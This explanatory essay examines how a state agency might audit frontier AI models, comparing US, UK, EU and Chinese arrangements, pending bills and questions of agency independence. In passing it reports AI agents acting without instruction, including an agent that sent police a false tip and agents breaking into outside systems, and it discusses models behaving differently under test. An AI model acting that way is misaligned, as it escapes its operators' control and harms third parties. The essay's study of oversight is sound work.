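# A government agency to audit large AI models: design, thresholds and the risk of regulatory capture

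## What it means to audit an AI model, and who does it now

An AI audit agency is a public body that examines the most powerful artificial intelligence models, and the companies that build them, to find out how dangerous the models are and how well the companies control them. Several governments already do parts of this work, but few can compel companies to take part. Anyone who wants a stronger agency has to decide what it should examine and how large or capable a model must be before it is audited. There is also a long-standing worry that a regulator that deals every day with a handful of rich firms may come to serve them, which scholars call regulatory capture.

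The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that make them. Most American bills define them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer by themselves, including running programs and sending messages, whereas older systems answered one question at a time.

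A developer knows far more about such a model than anyone outside the company. The model's abilities emerge from training, and the developer has to discover them by trying the model out. It can test unreleased versions without the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, and it has a record of everything the model has done on the company's own machines. A customer or an academic sees the finished product through a chat window. Ball and Frazier (2026) write in *Kicking the Tires* that, in computer security, developers understand what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against its misuse have a chance to prepare. Their example is Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could carry out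 a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that takes a person about 20 hours.

The gap may be widening. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they do what they do. Developers face this difficulty too, but they at least have direct access to the model.

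Some of the harm people fear from AI comes from misuse. A summary of White House policy, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), lists the cyber risks: models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits for them and run complex operations with very little human input. Governments have similar worries about biological and chemical weapons. Other harm comes from agents doing things nobody asked for, which three US agencies formally named "SI control incidents" in October 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI since September.) According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the term applies when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, for instance by making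 an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders. If a hacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies count it as instructed and treat the hacker as the cause. In one case mentioned in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

### Four activities that share a name

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, and much of the argument over auditing AI arises because they mean different ones.

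In a capability evaluation, testers run the model to find out what it can do. In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework, which is its written policy on what risks to test for and how to respond if it finds them. In an adequacy assessment, an assessor judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, regardless of whether the developer followed its rules. In continuous inspection, an examiner has standing access to the company, perhaps with a desk there, and follows the models and safeguards as they change.

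All four differ from licensing and from liability. Under licensing, the state forbids release until it has given permission, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines. Under liability, the developer releases what it likes and pays afterwards if a court holds it responsible for harm. An audit produces a finding, and somebody else must decide how to act on it. A regulator could make a good finding a condition of a licence, or a plaintiff could use a bad one as evidence in court. A government can also test products extensively without requiring permission before sale, as the US does with cars. AP draws the comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. American manufacturers nonetheless certify their own vehicles and sell them without waiting for the agency's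 approval.

Suppose, then, that a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack.

Testers doing a capability evaluation would first have to turn "help" into something they can count. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. The testers might recruit 100 people with no training in security, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and set everyone the task of breaking into a simulated company network. Say that 4 of the 50 people with the search engine get in, and 9 of the 50 with the model. That is 8 per cent against 18, a difference of 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly minus 3 points to plus 23. The developer could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. A critic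 could just as truthfully answer that the result is compatible with a very large one. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to about 6 to 14 points, and the developer's claim is in serious trouble. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is ordinary.)

So a great deal depends on how the testers set up the trial, and the method is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, released the first public draft of official American guidance on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Testers can also leave the novices out and have the model carry out the whole attack, as the British institute did with Mythos. If the model can do this alone, the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

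The testers could conclude, at most, whether these people, with this version of the model and these tools, got further than they would have without the model. A low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may have failed to bring it out. The trial also does not show how the company behaved. If the developer ran a similar trial in March, disliked the result and withheld it, outside testers would not learn of it by running the model in June.

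A compliance auditor would find the drawer, or at least have a reason to look for it. The auditor takes the developer's safety framework and asks for evidence that staff followed it. This includes checking whether they ran the cyber tests before release, whether they tested the version that customers got or an earlier one, and whether the person who had to sign off saw the full results. The auditor reads logs and emails, interviews staff, and can conclude that the company kept to its policy or broke it. This is close to what financial auditors do, and two competent auditors should mostly agree. The weakness is that the developer's own policy sets the standard. A developer whose framework requires only a multiple-choice quiz on hacking could give the quiz, record the score accurately and pass the audit, without making the claim about novices any less doubtful.

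An adequacy assessor examines the argument behind the developer's claim. The assessor asks which attackers the developer considered and which it left out, whether the trial participants were novices in the relevant sense or computer science students, and how hard the testers pushed the model. If the claim rests on filters that refuse hacking requests, the assessor also asks how long skilled people needed to get around them and whether the company would notice somebody trying. The assessor might conclude that the model does give novices real help but that the filters and account checks keep the risk tolerable, or that the evidence is too weak to justify the word "cannot". These findings are much closer to what the public wants to know, but they require somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable. Honest experts will differ on that, so the developer can contest an unwelcome finding as mere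 opinion. The assessment also covers the company only as it was during the weeks of the review.

Suppose that six weeks after release, security professionals complain that the model refuses legitimate work, and the developer loosens the filter. A month later, the developer connects the model to a tool that scans networks. Each change could affect whether the claim about novices still holds, but the people who tested, audited or assessed the model in June know about neither. An examiner with standing access would see both changes happen. The examiner could also read reports of near misses, which the three agencies' October document defines as events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The examiner could then conclude that the claim was true in June and false by September, which someone who visited only once could not do. But an examiner inside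 the company sees little of what customers do with the model on their own systems, depends on staff for explanations, and may grow used to the company's ways.

A licensing authority would not let a developer release the model until officials had accepted the evidence for the developer's claim, and a delay would cost the company money even if the claim were true. In a liability case, a court would consider the claim only after an attack, and the victim would probably have to show that the attacker used this model and would have failed without it. Both the officials and the judge would need somebody to have done at least one of the four kinds of work described above, because otherwise they would have to rely on the developer's word.

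### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The closest thing the United States has to a public auditor of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration has renamed it more than once, and since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff evaluate the capabilities of models with the developers' agreement.

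Anthropic and OpenAI made the earliest of these agreements, which the centre announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre will evaluate models before deployment and conduct targeted research. It also says the centre has renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that the centre may also assess models after release, and that developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

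That last term matters for a claim like the one about novices. Tests of the public version measure the model and its filters together, while tests of the version without filters show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model. Testers need both results to tell whether the model is weak at hacking or its filters are blocking it. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether testers get both versions, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no federal law.

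The centre is also small. AP reported in November 2026 that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent director, and that it had stopped publishing its research. It has also begun to report informally to the White House, which bears on its independence. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money the job needs. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in January 2027.

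Britain's AI Security Institute does the same kind of work on a larger scale. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025, and runs it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models directly, often before release. No statute requires developers to give them access, and they cannot delay a release. The Mythos result shows how much a well-funded public tester can find out on those terms. But the company behind Mythos had already decided to keep the model back and had good reason to want its judgement confirmed, so the result does not show how the arrangement would work with a developer in a hurry to launch.

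### The June order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that brings the American security services into model testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability in cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

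The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access lets them repair their systems. The order sets no waiting time before release to the public. The length of the 30-day period was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, records that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not become a covered model. One clause also bars officials from reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

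The order therefore provides for voluntary evaluation of models' capabilities. In principle, this would suit the claim about novices well, since government hackers with a month of access could test that claim thoroughly. But outsiders would find it hard to learn the result, or even the pass mark. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, which is for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that officials had not released the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the leading developers discussed the framework at the White House that week,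 and that smaller ones were unhappy to be left without the text. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, because publishing it would tell attackers what to practise and let developers train their models to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the director of the NSA both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it, because no outside expert can then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already hold the clearances, so the test could stay secret.

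The president made all this voluntary partly as a matter of policy, since the order opens with a refusal to burden the industry, and perhaps partly for legal reasons. Ball and Frazier argued a month earlier that no existing statute clearly allows a president to compel the vetting of models. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used in 2023 to require model testing through an executive order that Trump later rescinded. In their reading, the act's information-gathering powers are meant for inspecting company books and finding weak points in supply chains, and forcing a developer to hand over a model does not fit that purpose. They expected developers to cooperate anyway, because a short voluntary test is the best way to avoid a compulsory one. That is a shrewd account of the incentive, but the incentive lasts only as long as developers believe that compulsory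 testing might otherwise be introduced.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves still more to the companies. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The accord is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have the reports go to an independent committee of its board.

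Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what is intended, this is a compliance audit of its control systems and the records they leave. An auditor who did only this could confirm that the filter against hacking requests works as designed without asking whether novices can get round it. A company may invite its auditor to go further, but AP observed that the large developers can also limit an outside evaluator's access and dispense with the evaluation, and that the administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep their word. The accord also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or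 for a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Congress had not done so by early December. AP reported on 4 December that several bills and discussion drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating, but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Some states have passed their own laws, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should override them.

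### Binding rules in Europe and China

In the European Union, the duties are law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents.

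The developer does most of the testing, and the AI Office mainly reviews what the developer reports. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign send the Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and must address offensive hacking among other risks. The developer in the example would therefore have to explain in writing why it believes that novices gain nothing from the model, and officials could tell it that its reasons were poor. This makes the Office's work a compliance audit with a strong element of adequacy assessment. The work starts with paperwork, but the Act also lets the Office evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines.

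China's rules are also binding and come closest to a licence. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies do not release a chatbot to the public until the filing has gone through. The provider does much of the assessment itself and submits the results, so officials work largely from documents, but the process also involves putting questions to the model. A technical standard for these assessments requires the provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse.

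Most of those questions test whether the model's answers are politically unacceptable, discriminatory, or in breach of somebody's rights. A model could pass them all and still walk a novice through an attack on a hospital's network if the question bank didn't include that request. The Measures also cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally, however capable the model is.

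## Who should audit: a new agency, an existing department or licensed private firms

At present the developer either does most of the testing itself or decides what officials may test. Supporters of a dedicated state auditor think neither arrangement is good enough for a dangerous model. They argue that developers hold the information that matters and profit from favourable findings, and that an auditor whom a developer chooses and pays will come to share that interest. In their view, only the state can force a company to open its files, and only the state has access to classified information about the threat. Because so few people can do the work, they also think a country should gather them in one place.

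Each step meets a serious objection, and someone who accepts every step could still end up wanting something other than a new agency.

### The argument for a state auditor

Few dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but it is less clear that an auditor would close the gap. A model's abilities often surprise the people who trained it, and an inspector with a legal right to every document still has to know which one to ask for. Making companies publish their test results for academics, rivals and journalists to scrutinize would cost less and would help, but the results would cover only the tests each company chose to run and write up. An auditor with access to five or six companies can compare their tests. If four developers check whether their models behave differently when they detect a test, and a fifth doesn't, the auditor will notice the omission and can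 ask about it.

The profit motive can lead a developer to take too much risk even if it is sincere about safety, because it pays for only part of the damage from an accident. Developers do have plenty of reasons to avoid a disaster. Anthropic kept Mythos back at some cost to itself, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's draft federal bill, under which outside evaluators would regularly review Anthropic and its competitors. But suppose, with made-up numbers, that launching a month early earns a developer $1 billion and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the public $2 trillion. The expected cost of the early launch is $2 billion. If the developer thinks courts would make it pay for a tenth of the damage, it counts only $200 million and launches.

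Defenders of private auditing can point to company accounts. Firms choose and pay the accountants who check their books, yet most published accounts are roughly right, because an accountant's approval is worth little if they are known to sign anything. But reputation only works this way if mistakes come to light. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of money, whereas a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons might run for years without incident, and a careless auditor would look as good as a careful one during that time. AI auditors would also have very few customers. An auditor with four large clients could lose perhaps a quarter of its income over one harsh report, and a trial with pollution auditors in India supported the worry that such dependence makes reports more lenient.

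Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, is among those who make the claim about state secrets. On 17 November 2026 he argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about most of them today. But the government grants the clearances, and hundreds of thousands of private contractors' employees already hold one. Congress can also compel developers to open their records to a private firm. Intelligence about what a hostile state is trying to do with AI models is much harder to contract out, because agencies are reluctant to share it even with each other. The government therefore has to take part, but that doesn't mean it needs a new agency, since the NSA already has the intelligence and the cleared staff.

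The shortage of skilled auditors is a reason to put them in one agency rather than have six departments each hire three. But even a single agency might struggle to fill its posts, because a researcher good enough to catch what a developer's own staff missed can earn several times a federal salary by joining the developer. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing time. Britain's institute has done better at hiring, with more money and some freedom from ordinary pay scales, so the problem may be manageable. Relying on one team also creates a risk that flaws in its methods would go unnoticed, because the country would have no other team to catch them.

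Audits are likely to have blind spots because adequate tests do not exist yet. Even the official American guidance on measuring uplift is only a draft. A state monopoly on testing could lock in today's poor methods as official procedure for a decade. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for the main alternative, made this case in a July press release. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned against writing the perfect rules and "freezing them in place", and called for a competitive market of private verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

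This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes but a weaker one to keep the state out of testing, because an agency can revise its methods, publish the unclassified ones and pay two outside teams to test the same model separately. Competition also improves only what the customer wants, and a developer that has to buy an audit may want one that is quick and finds little. If so, competing auditors will get better at supplying it. Fathom answers that the government can withdraw the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. That requires officials to tell a good method from a bad one before the failure, which nobody can now do with much confidence, so the lack of adequate tests is a problem for the private model too.

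On balance, there is a strong case for a public body with compulsory access and staff able to judge other people's tests, but a much weaker one for having that body run every test itself.

### From licensing models to licensing auditors

The early American proposals were more ambitious. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, outlined a law under which an independent oversight body would do the licensing. Neither proposal reached a vote.

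In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a narrower version, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have designed a test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, developers would have run it, and officials would have had 90 days to review the results. They could have prohibited a model's release if they found the risks insufficiently mitigated. To address the shortage of skilled staff, eight agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one person for a year or more, and the office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

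By the summer of 2026, the leading House bill proposed licensing auditors instead of models. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Like Obernolte's bill on CAISI, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

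A developer above the bill's lower company-size threshold would have to hire an outside firm for a yearly compliance audit. The firm would need relevant expertise but not a licence, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO). The verifier would continually assess whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

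To get a licence, a firm would send a plan to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would set out the firm's benchmarks and methods, how it would get developers to correct deficiencies, how it would keep up with the technology, and who would do the work. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the firm had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Licensed verifiers would have to report where their money came from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

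The rules on losing a licence are the most original part. The under secretary would have to revoke it if the verifier's methods became obsolete, if something compromised its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. A verifier would then have something to lose by wrongly clearing a model, as well as by criticising one. Verifiers would probably respond by listing every weakness they could think of, as doctors who fear lawsuits order too many scans, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

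The standard that verifiers would apply is odder, because the bill counts safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A firm paid by the developer would have to weigh the value of faster drug discovery or cheaper office work against a small chance of many deaths. Experts in hacking or virology have no special skill in that comparison, and voters expect a government to answer for such decisions. The under secretary could narrow the verifier's discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill gives no guidance on how many jobs saved or diseases cured would justify how much risk.

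Much therefore depends on the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then judge whether a private firm's method of testing for bioweapons was good enough. That would take staff who could almost run the tests themselves. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary of commerce needs. The essay attributes this to a drafting accident. In a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, most of these duties fell to the director of CAISI, whom the secretary would have appointed. That draft also authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER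 Act does not mention CAISI.

Congressional committee jurisdictions probably contributed to this. As Saxena reported, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it up. The science committee took the bill on CAISI, and Energy and Commerce took the one on verifiers. In the CAISI text published by the House Science Committee (2026), the secretary would again appoint the director. If both bills passed as they stood, one Commerce Department office would have expertise in testing models and another would decide whose tests were good enough, but neither bill would require the two to work together.

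Trahan has since proposed giving the job to an Office of AI Security, whose head the Senate would confirm. She published a summary of the revision on 19 November 2026 but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Confirmation would matter more than usual in 2027, because Democrats will have a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If that majority rejected a nominee, the president could install that person only temporarily, if at all.

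Anthropic's draft would give the state a smaller role. According to Baker Botts, its evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and registration usually means that officials keep a list without vouching for the people on it. Even so, the sides in the debate are closest on private auditing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet in September that third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. Nat Purser, the campaigner for compulsory audits, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but asked for further changes to the text.

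### Testing by the Energy Department or the NSA

Two other bills would have the government run the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with S. 2938 (text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill, which had not become law as of early December 2026, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists used to classified work.

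The bill would require developers to take part in capability evaluations and to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Officials would run classified tests using testers as skilled as real attackers and, where feasible, bring in independent assessors and test models blind. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks, but it could release the model however bad the report was, because the bill bans release only for developers that fail to take part.

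Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to help Congress decide what a permanent regulator should look like. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a design for it, including whether to create a new agency, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a sensible way to start while the tests are immature. The list of things to test for is less sensible, because it runs from loss of control over a model to "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. A nuclear laboratory is no better placed than anyone else to forecast how a chatbot will affect jobs in accountancy.

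The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the NSA examine models and the Commerce Department write the regulations. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version, along with information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reported that developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. That requirement makes this bill the closest to the old licensing proposals. In early December the bill was before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

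If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from an agency that sits on applications, but it also means that understaffing the reviews would be the surest way to weaken the law. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it would have reason to use a model that finds unknown software flaws as well as to report it as dangerous. It has not always managed this conflict well even with single flaws. In 2017, attackers disabled computers in British hospitals with the help of a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA. The agency would also need to borrow biologists from elsewhere, since its expertise is in codebreaking and hacking.

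### Examiners inside the companies

Both bills would produce a judgement about a model when it is released. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would instead station federal examiners inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal bank supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks.

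An embedded examiner could follow changes as they happened, including changes to models the company uses internally and never releases. A licensed verifier with access to records at any time might see many of the same things, but the developer would pay the verifier, whereas the government would pay the examiner. Examiners at different companies would also report to one office, which could compare their findings. Verifiers would each work for a separate client, so the licensing office would have to combine their reports to make the same comparison.

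Stationing five examiners at each of ten companies would take 50 people, as many as Romney's bill would have exempted from civil-service pay rules. That would leave none of them at headquarters to run tests or check the examiners' reports. The examiners would also work every day at companies that could offer them better jobs.

Bank supervision suggests a less obvious drawback, which is secrecy. Bank examiners often get changes made through private pressure, and most of their findings are confidential by law. This helps bankers speak frankly and prevents a critical report from starting a run on a bank. AI examiners working under similar rules might get a filter repaired within days, when a public audit would take months, but outsiders could not tell whether the examiners were getting problems fixed or overlooking them.

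### What the states have done

New York has gone furthest towards a public auditor. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office to assess large developers and report on them every year. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to examining rich and complicated companies, but their expertise is mostly in balance sheets.

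Illinois chose private auditors. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was the first serious attempt to license private verifiers. Under its original version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote California's AB 1405 to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

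The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations of this kind on developers, and Trahan's office lists the New York and Illinois laws among those the bill targets. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal penalties. Her November revision would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The difference between the two versions matters because New York's office answers to a governor, and the president cannot dismiss its head.

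### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Supporters of a new agency usually want it to be independent, a term with a narrow meaning in American law. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* defines an independent agency as one whose leaders the president is barred by statute from removing for political reasons. Congress usually gave such an agency several commissioners from both parties, with fixed terms that outlasted a presidency. The heads of ordinary departments, such as Commerce and Energy, serve only as long as the president wants them.

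The Supreme Court has now taken away most of this protection. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued with a precedent on her side. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court had upheld the same clause, reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature.

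The justices ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president, who can answer for its use only if he can dismiss the people who exercise it. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. It overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the observation that the president need not have the power to remove members of a body with no executive power.

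That exception is of little use to an AI auditor. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". An audit body that orders a developer to hand over a model is surely doing that, and the power to compel access is the main reason for wanting a state auditor. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give a body that power and also protect its leaders from removal by the president.

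Even if an AI agency only tested models and published the results, its leaders might not be protected from being fired by the president without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) lists agencies whose protections the dissenting justices thought were now in doubt, including the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day as *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency could hardly claim a similar tradition, though the National Law Review's article describes the constitutional question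 as still unsettled.

The ruling also makes the job security of lower-ranking officials somewhat less certain. The Court did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head, such as the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. In practice, the president could tell the secretary to dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service says the decision may also affect civil servants' job protection. Embedded examiners would depend on that protection when they wrote unfavorable reports about companies with allies in the White House.

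Congress still has some tools. It can require Senate confirmation, which influences whom a president nominates but doesn't keep that person in office. It can also require a quorum, a minimum number of members present before a commission may act, or a supermajority vote. On a commission of three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. The president could respond by firing the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC, but then the commission could not act at all. If developers needed its approval to release a model, their launches would be held up and they would press the White House to fill the seats. If they could release once a deadline passed, as under the NSA bill, they would benefit from the paralysis.

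Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, also pointed out that Congress can struggle to take back strong powers it has given an agency. If it dislikes how a president uses them and votes to repeal them, the president will probably veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Lawmakers who want the audit body to be powerful should assume that a president they distrust will one day run it.

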